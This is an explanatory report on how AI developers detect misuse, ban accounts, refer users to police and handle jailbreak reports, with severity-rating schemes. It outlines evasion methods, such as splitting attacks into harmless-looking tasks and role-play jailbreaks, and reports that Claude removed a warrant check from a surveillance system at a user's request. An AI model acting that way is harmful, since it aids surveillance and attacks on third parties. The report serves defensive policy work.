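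Anthropic decided that the risk was too great for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From 9 June 2026, it kept their prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Cloud resellers had to enforce the rule too. AWS listed Fable 5 as unavailable to Amazon Bedrock customers who hadn't agreed to let Amazon keep the data and share it with Anthropic.

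Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for the rule. Sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the connection. Criminals also steal login details from businesses, and the developer needs to know what a customer's normal traffic looks like to notice when someone else has taken over the account.

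An attacker could get around a 30-day retention window by sending one piece of a plan every five weeks, but a task with dozens of steps would then take years. Anthropic can also keep data for longer once it has opened a safety investigation, which makes it much more useful to suspect an attacker early. Somewhat longer retention would catch a few more slow attackers, but every extra month adds to what a hacker could steal from the logs.

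### Letting the customer keep the records

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose developer kept their data. Banks and law firms have strict rules about who may see certain documents, and they have made promises to their clients. Data retention became a point of competition in August, when OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

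OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts and answers stay on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

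In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of traffic, stored in the customer's cloud account, for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. The customer's staff review whatever it finds.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Can software look across requests? | Who can read what it flags |
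|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API default | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI keeps nothing | No | Nobody at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Yes | No human reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged content only | Only among flagged content | OpenAI |
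| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Yes | The customer |

OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs the data to investigate or prevent severe harm. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

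Leaving the records with the customer works well when the customer is honest and has a good security team. Wells Fargo's staff can tell whether an employee should have been testing a payment server, and they have good reason to stop a thief who is using the bank's account. It also gives the job of clearing false positives to people who understand the activity. It works much less well when the customer is a shell company, because the person who receives the alert may be the attacker. It may also fail against a dishonest employee who can see the alerts.

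The developer also has less evidence when it decides what to do. If OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, it can't check whether the software wrongly flagged an innocent conversation, and a small customer without security staff may not know how to prove that the conversation was innocent. It is also harder to compare customers when each keeps its own data under its own keys. Developers should therefore offer customer-held storage only to organisations whose identity and ownership they have checked.

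In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these private systems, proposes encryption and remote attestation, a way for an outsider to confirm which software a server is running. The technology isn't finished, and Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because developers need to change their detection software quickly when attackers find a way round it, but every change gives the customer something new to verify.

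Anthropic has meanwhile relaxed its own rule. In November the default was still to keep data for at least 30 days, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic and can withdraw the option if somebody misuses it. This is a reasonable risk with a large, well-known bank. But Anthropic had argued that it couldn't reliably detect stolen business logins without keeping data, and by that reasoning it can't reliably detect a thief who uses an exempt customer's login.

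### What Anthropic's ban figures reveal

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.45 million bans for July to December 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic reported:

| January to June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million | |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% of bans |
| Bans overturned | 42,000 | 11% of appeals |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but misuse may not have. Claude may have gained many users, or Anthropic may have got better at finding bad accounts or become more willing to ban people. A few organised groups can also produce a large share of the bans. The proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once could have led to many bans by itself.

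The total also mixes different offences. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules about which countries it serves. A student who used Claude from an unsupported country and a criminal who tried to write ransomware each count as one ban. The figures don't show how many dangerous users Anthropic stopped, how much they had done before it caught them, or how many it missed.

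The appeals also don't show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, only 0.4% of the total, but most banned users never appealed. If Anthropic had wrongly banned those users as often as the ones who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because a fraudster who loses one of a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people also don't appeal, and Anthropic may reject some appeals that it should accept.

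Anthropic could get a much better estimate by asking reviewers who had no part in the original decisions to re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If they found that 10% were wrong, the true rate across all bans would very probably be between 8% and 12%. At 20 minutes a case, the audit would take about 333 hours, or two months' work for one person. Publishing the results separately for cybersecurity, biology and location bans would show which of Anthropic's detection systems make the most mistakes.

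## Deciding when to report a user to the authorities

Once reviewers conclude that an account is dangerous, the developer has to decide who else to tell. Calling the police is irreversible, unlike a mistaken ban, which the developer can reverse in minutes.

| Response | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account and tell nobody | Ends this account's access | The user may return under another name, and nobody else learns of the danger |
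| Keep watching | May reveal accomplices, targets and other accounts | The harm may continue in the meantime |
| Warn the victims | They can shut the attacker out | The developer has to know who they are |
| Tell other companies | Makes it harder to switch to a rival's model | Spreads suspicion about somebody who may be innocent |
| Refer the user to an authority | Involves people who can search, question and arrest | Can do serious harm to an innocent user |

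Banning a user protects people only to the extent that the model added to the danger. A hacker who loses access to Claude loses a useful tool, but someone planning a shooting hardly needs a chatbot, so their conversations matter mainly as evidence of what they might do. If the developer only closes the account, that person is about as dangerous as before, and the developer can no longer see new conversations that might reveal their intentions.

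OpenAI has milder options than calling the police when users talk about violence. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* says ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause their accounts if this keeps happening. It also plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. Telling a parent will often be better than sending the police, though not if the parent is the person in danger.

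### What US law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. Its emergency exception lets a company give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Disclosure is voluntary, and the exception still applies if the company's belief turns out to be wrong. Congress wrote the law with email in mind, so lawyers can argue about how far it covers chatbots, but OpenAI's policy uses almost the same test.

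The exception covers a threatened shooting better than it covers stolen data, which rarely puts anyone's life at risk, or a research project that might become dangerous in several years. In those cases, a developer needs another legal basis, such as the Act's exception for protecting the company's own rights and property. The Act places fewer limits on records such as names and IP addresses, which a company may give to anyone except a government, so developers can warn each other more easily.

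Child sexual abuse material is the main case in which a developer has to report. A company that learns of such material on its service must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. A large company that deliberately fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. OpenAI and Anthropic also search for the material, although the law doesn't require this. According to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025, NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

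Reports of child sexual abuse material are numerous because the decision to report is usually simple. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Developers have no similar set of known examples for conversations that suggest a user is planning a murder, so someone has to judge what the user meant.

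The authorities can also make a legal demand for a user's data. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires US authorities to have at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for the contents of conversations. The company usually tells the user before it discloses anything. Police can request data in an emergency without a court's approval, but they have to explain why they can't wait. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten such emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

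The table compares these routes. The referral figures come from *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), and the others come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Route | Who starts it | Must the developer act? | OpenAI's figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral about possible violence | Developer | No | Over 200, July to September |
| Child abuse report | Developer | Yes, once it knows | 126,597, January to June |
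| Emergency request | Police | No | 28, January to June |
| Legal demand | Police or prosecutors | Yes, if valid | 620 for account records and 146 for content, January to June |

The number of child abuse reports is larger than the number of people involved, because OpenAI may report the same user several times.

When a developer voluntarily refers a user to the police, its staff decide whether there is enough evidence to let the police read the user's messages, a decision a judge makes when the police seek a warrant. The staff usually decide without hearing from the user. They therefore need a clear threshold, and three recent episodes show how hard it is to set one.

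### A spying campaign with victims who could be warned

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and split the attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate.

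Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after it first detected the activity. Anthropic doesn't give the date of its first warning, so a victim could have waited up to ten days for one.

Ten days is a long time in an attack like this. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one of Anthropic's examples, it searched a stolen database and sorted the contents by intelligence value in two to six hours, and the human operator checked the results in 5 to 20 minutes. An organisation that learned of the theft on the tenth day could have done little except work out what it had lost.

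Developers should warn victims before finishing an investigation, because a bank, for example, can block an attacker without knowing which country the attacker works for. The bank can also help check the developer's suspicion, since it knows whether it hired someone to attack its network to test its security. If it did, its security team will have spent a few hours on a false alarm.

Anthropic banned each account immediately, which alerted the attackers. Waiting might have exposed more of the group, but Anthropic would have knowingly let the attackers keep using its product to rob people. Waiting is easier to defend when an attacker is still preparing and the developer can block the most harmful requests without closing the account.

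### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

The five biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) were much harder to judge. The research in each case could support either medicine or biological weapons.

| Case | What Anthropic saw | How far its safeguards got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, for work at a military institute | Classifier blocked the original requests |
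| 2 | Weeks of planning for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers confined the user to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | None; Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | An atlas of animal venoms and software to optimise toxins, with new painkillers among the stated aims | Very little |
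| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme, with progress reports that the user wanted kept vague | Very little |

The first case began with a single blocked request. Anthropic investigated because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform hid its traffic behind American servers and a zero data retention service. Its developer later modified it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

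Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the first, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with the affected AI labs and government authorities. It doesn't describe any such sharing in the other four, although it says in the report's introduction that it shared intelligence "where appropriate". It also doesn't say whether officials received the scientists' names or only an account of how the platform worked.

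Anthropic told the public less, withholding the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, that it doesn't claim they meant harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

All five users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, so the company could ban them without proving what the research was for. It cites only those restrictions as the reason for the bans in the fourth and fifth cases. It couldn't use the same grounds to ban a scientist in Boston who asked the same questions from a properly registered account.

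Anthropic says that deciding when to report users would be simpler if malicious ones stated their intentions, but competent ones don't, and some scientists may not know what their work is for. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. So even an honest answer from a researcher might not reveal the work's purpose.

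Reporting everyone with a worrying employer would also fail. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, so referring them all would have meant reporting mainly harmless scientists.

A better approach is to share different information at different levels of suspicion. A developer can tell officials that a hidden platform is serving virologists at military institutes even if it knows nothing about any individual's motives. It should have considerably more evidence before naming one of them, such as a stated wish to cause harm or an attempt to conceal what an experiment would produce. The fifth researcher's request for vague progress reports is some evidence of concealment, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague to stop rivals from copying it.

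Anthropic had less reason to hesitate when a user's purpose was clear. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, test-fired a rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with government and industry. It also told government authorities about a user linked to Iran who was compiling handbooks for targeting US naval forces.

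Sometimes the user is working for the authorities who would receive the report. One Claude user, probably a consultant in Bamako, built a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Reporting this to the Malian government would have been pointless. Anthropic banned the account, but the system could keep running without Claude because it used local models. Publishing the case at least informed Malian journalists and opposition figures of the surveillance they faced.

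### Telling other companies

The chikungunya platform shows why developers need to talk to each other. Anthropic's ban kept the platform's operator away for only a few days, and the operator could send a competitor the requests that Claude refused. If one company acts alone, a dangerous user may move to whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

Other companies may also hold the missing evidence. Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. These characters talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third model to produce pictures. Each model's task looked fairly ordinary. Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details relevant to them, and told Apple and Google how the studio had tricked their app stores.

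Sharing banned users' names between companies could create a blacklist that nobody can appeal. If Anthropic wrongly bans a chemist and passes her name to other companies, she could lose access to every leading model at once, and those companies might treat the shared warning as independent evidence. Developers can avoid most of this risk by sharing technical details, such as web domains and server addresses, and having each company find its own evidence before banning anyone. They should also send a correction when an appeal succeeds.

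Technology companies already use a programme called Lantern to share signals about accounts that break their child safety rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* points to Lantern in arguing that stopping predators requires coordination across many organisations.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

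OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its automated system had flagged the account because she had discussed scenarios involving gun violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The public doesn't know exactly what she wrote. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack but refused to give them to the provincial government.

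The two sides also disagree about what the reviewers concluded. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the reviewers did find a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI over the case, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the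 Canadian authorities.

OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that it was cautious because referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. This is a fair concern about referrals in general, but it matters little compared with a credible risk of a shooting.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack. After police released Van Rootselaar's name, the company discovered she had used a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

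In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use. Mental health and behavioural experts were already helping with difficult cases. OpenAI had also made its referral criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

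OpenAI had been revising those rules for months by the time of the letter. It could have reviewed its earlier bans for violence as soon as it relaxed the criteria, and might have found this account before the attack. It evidently still had the records, since it later gave them to the police. Any developer that lowers its threshold should recheck old cases, starting with the most serious.

British Columbia's lawsuit claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is possible, but nobody can know. Officers might have taken away weapons or found her help, or they might have left after the teenager denied everything. Even then, they would have had eight months to connect OpenAI's warning with anything else they learned about her.

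### Where the threshold should be

The three episodes imply quite different thresholds.

| Case | Severity | Specificity | Imminence | Threshold implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Stolen data, some of it from governments | Identifiable victims | Already happening | Tell victims and authorities about a crime in progress, even if nobody's life is at risk |
| Chikungunya platform, 2026 | Possibly an epidemic | No target or stated intent | Unknown | Tell officials about an organised operation without first proving what it is for |
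| Tumbler Ridge, under the 2025 rule | Several deaths | No planning that OpenAI found credible | No known date | Refer only if an attack seems both credible and close |
| Tumbler Ridge, under the newer rule | Several deaths | Not essential | Some risk that it is close | Refer a credible danger even if the plan is incomplete |

Imminence is the weakest of the three tests. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been wrong not to call the police in June 2025 even if it correctly judged that no attack was imminent. Conversations rarely reveal the date of a planned attack, and after a ban the developer may not see the person's plans become more definite.

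OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, it must be reading "imminent" loosely. A clearer test would be whether it is safe to wait. That also seems compatible with the emergency exception, which depends on whether the disclosure can wait and doesn't require knowing when the attack will happen.

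In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo notes that OpenAI's October announcement linked to a report on this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots.

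The man's threat was as severe as it could be, and he named a victim. But he had talked for two months without attacking anyone, so a reviewer applying the 2025 rule strictly might have decided that no attack was imminent. OpenAI was right to refer him under the safe-to-wait test, because an eight-year-old can't protect himself from his father and a mistaken decision to wait couldn't be corrected later.

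OpenAI's handling of the referral is more open to criticism. The lawyer says that it handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Without those replies, the authorities may be unable to tell whether "I will do it on Sunday" is a confession or part of a crime story that the chatbot is helping to write. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine whole conversations. A referral should therefore include the replies, the most plausible innocent explanation and anything the reviewer is unsure about.

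If the farmer had written only that he wanted to kill "people", without mentioning his son, the case would look more like OpenAI's description of Tumbler Ridge. The developer would then need some sign that he was preparing to act, such as buying a weapon, visiting a possible target or opening a new account after a ban for violence. One such sign should be enough for an urgent review by a specialist, and two would usually justify a referral. If there are none, keeping the account open and watching it closely makes more sense than banning it, provided the model refuses to help with violence.

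The farmer's case also passed through two agencies before it reached the local police. Such a delay could be fatal, so developers should agree on direct contacts in every country where they have many users, as OpenAI promised to do in Canada.

### Surveillance, false accusations and frightened users

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer threats against others to the police, and the announcement drew immediate criticism. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find out where users were, and what would stop "swatters" from posing as someone else and making threats so that armed police raid that person's home.

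In response to worries about surveillance, OpenAI says that only trained staff with limited access read flagged conversations, and that it refers few of them to the authorities. This is a good answer to the fear that employees browse private chats, but it is less reassuring to people who don't want software judging everything they type. However, OpenAI would need much of that software anyway to enforce its bans, so ending referrals would do little for privacy unless it also stopped scanning conversations.

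Swatting is easier to deal with because, before naming anyone, the developer can check whether the account's payment details, usual location and history fit the supposed owner. It should then tell the police how confident it is that this person wrote the messages. Its confidence should be very low if the account is a week old, has no payment card and is in a stranger's name.

False accusations are unavoidable because few people who talk about violence go on to commit it. Suppose one in 20 of OpenAI's 200 referrals concerned someone who would otherwise have attacked. The police would have a chance to stop ten attacks, but would also visit 190 people who would not have attacked anyone. Most people would probably accept that if the visit was a calm conversation at the door, but would find it much harder to accept if it meant an armed raid or 54 days in a cell. The right threshold therefore depends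 partly on how the local police behave.

Referrals could also frighten away people who need help. A man who has violent thoughts but would never act on them may stop discussing them with ChatGPT, and he may have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI responded to this kind of concern in 2025 by excluding suicidal users from referrals on privacy grounds, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

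Therapists have faced the same difficulty for decades. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Californians still go to therapy despite this duty. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone, whereas OpenAI's reviewers mostly work from a transcript. This is a reason to use experts, but it doesn't justify ignoring a credible threat.

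There is also some pressure now to make referrals compulsory. In the US, a law that forced developers to search conversations for threats could make prosecutions harder. The Constitution limits searches by the government, but generally not searches that a private company chooses to make. Defendants could therefore argue that the companies were acting for the police and ask courts to throw out the evidence. A duty to report only the threats that staff have already found would carry less of this risk, and the child abuse law works in a similar way. But this duty might lead some companies to report everything out of caution, and others to stop looking for threats so that they have nothing to report.

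A Canadian provincial government is suing OpenAI for telling the police too little, while Canadian privacy commissioners have found that the company collected personal information for training without adequate safeguards or consent, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. OpenAI could satisfy both the province and the commissioners by collecting less data about everyone and acting faster on the few conversations that alarm its own reviewers.

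Outsiders can't yet judge whether OpenAI's threshold is right. OpenAI has said it made over 200 referrals, but not which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how many were mistakes. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of these details. It could ask police forces what happened after each referral and publish the totals, including how often officers decided the person posed no threat.

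## Telling government quickly when safeguards fail

Officials sometimes need to hear about a fault in the developer's own safeguards. A referral concerns one user, but a jailbreak that works for one person will often work for anyone who learns of it. If someone posts one on a forum, thousands of people may try it overnight. Developers also have a commercial reason to report jailbreaks to officials themselves and explain them. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a jailbreak report from Amazon.

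An escalation channel is an agreed route for passing on urgent information, with named people and time limits. For a jailbreak, it needs seven steps:

1. Somebody receives the report, at any hour.
2. An engineer tries to reproduce it.
3. The safeguards team rates how serious it is.
4. A person on call decides what to block or switch off.
5. That person gives a named official a first notice, even if the rating isn't finished.
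6. Engineers build a fix and search past traffic for anyone who used the jailbreak.
7. Testers outside the company attack the fix.

### Taking in reports from outsiders

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that most developers do badly at the first step. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. According to the paper, in August only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Google's users could press a thumbs-down button or fill in a legal complaint form, but neither had room to describe how a jailbreak worked. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response, although the email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

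Anthropic's newest reporting route, a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, is worth copying in most respects. It runs through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, and anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay them. Saving this money looks like a mistake, because Anthropic has itself warned that a researcher with no well-paid legitimate route may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

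The rules are much stricter for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Both companies run bounty programmes for these risks, but researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such agreements can stop researchers from telling governments or other developers what they found. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak could help a terrorist before anyone fixes it. But this doesn't justify keeping the jailbreak from the government, and a developer could quickly add an exception for officials to the contract.

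Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor its main submission channels 24 hours a day. Reports will arrive by other routes, such as a cloud reseller's support desk, a government tester or a social media post, and all should go into the same queue. Quick acknowledgement matters because a researcher who hears nothing for a week is more likely to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent body to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer and the relevant government offices at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988. It passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishes advisories after the fix. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process. A central body would save researchers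 from contacting six companies separately. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, so its security would need to be at least as good as the developers'.

### Reproducing the fault and giving a first notice

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a jailbreak doesn't work. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time. With 30 tries, the chance is about 4%. The engineer should use an ordinary account with the live safeguards on, then give the same task to other public models to see whether the jailbreak provides anything they don't.

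The person on call needs the authority to tighten a classifier or suspend one ability at any hour without an executive's approval. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and gives the example of one already having a devastating effect on power grids or banks. That commitment takes effect very late. It would be better to act immediately once an engineer reproduces a jailbreak that works across several dangerous tasks, whether or not anyone has used it.

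Finding the right official can take longer than reproducing the jailbreak. While the June executive order was taking shape, Anthropic dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. A developer shouldn't have to contact all of them in an emergency. Developers and the government should agree on one duty officer and one deputy, and test the phone numbers every month. Having these contacts matters more while CAISSI reportedly lacks a permanent head.

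Anthropic has promised to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks. It gives no number of hours, and in that sequence the notice comes last. For anything that looks broad, the developer should call within about two hours of reproducing it. The first notice can be short:

- which models and products the jailbreak affects
- what it appears to unlock, and how often it worked
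- whether the developer has seen anyone use it
- what the developer has already blocked
- what it doesn't know yet
- when the next update will come, and from whom

The company should send the working prompt separately from the alert, and only to people who will test it. An email that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous in itself, and the duty officer doesn't need the prompt to decide whether to warn the electricity companies.

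Anthropic has also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. Testers should reword the jailbreak and combine it with others, because a classifier can learn to recognise one prompt without recognising the idea behind it. They should also measure how often the fix fails. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Account review then has to catch the attacker's roughly 99 blocked attempts.

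### The four criteria for severity

Engineers and officials can't discuss the urgency of a jailbreak well if they mean different things by "serious", and before June they had no shared scale. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem.

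In July, Anthropic turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score each criterion and add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were three times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

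The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a later version in November. Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework uses scores from 0 to 3 and slightly different names for the criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what the lowest and highest scores mean.

| Anthropic's criterion | Forum's name | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
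|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
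| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak's output would help with hacking, and the score is high if it would speed up even an expert hacker. Ease of weaponization depends on how little skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but requires someone with months of practice at manipulating chatbots would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

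Capability gain matters most in both versions. In Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated informational however easy it is to use. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the developer can deal with it through its ordinary policies.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings therefore go out of date, so a developer should review its open cases whenever a capable new model comes out.

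The Forum's version of the scale isn't ready for use. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks and take public comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware says the Forum advises against relying on it before then. It also finds the scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Both scales cover only hacking, so developers have no equivalent shared scale for biology jailbreaks.

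### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher spends three evenings wrapping a request in a long spy story before the model finds a password flaw in one brand of home router. The trick works about one time in ten on that router and fails on every other product. Two public models can find the same flaw with a little more prompting.

In another case, a researcher finds a paragraph that anyone can paste in front of a request to make the model write exploits, build malware and plan break-ins as well as it would without safeguards. The researcher needed several weeks to find the paragraph but used an ordinary account, and has told only the developer.

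| Criterion | Router story | Universal paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 3 | 10 |

The totals are a simplification, and another rater might move either by a point or two. That wouldn't change the response much.

| Part of the response | Router story | Universal paragraph |
|---|---|---|
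| Who acts | Safeguards team, next working day | Person on call, immediately |
| Temporary protection | None, since a wider block would mostly stop honest requests | Block the paragraph; if variants still work, suspend high-risk cyber work on ordinary accounts |
| Search of past traffic | Accounts that sent this story | Every account, for the paragraph and anything like it |
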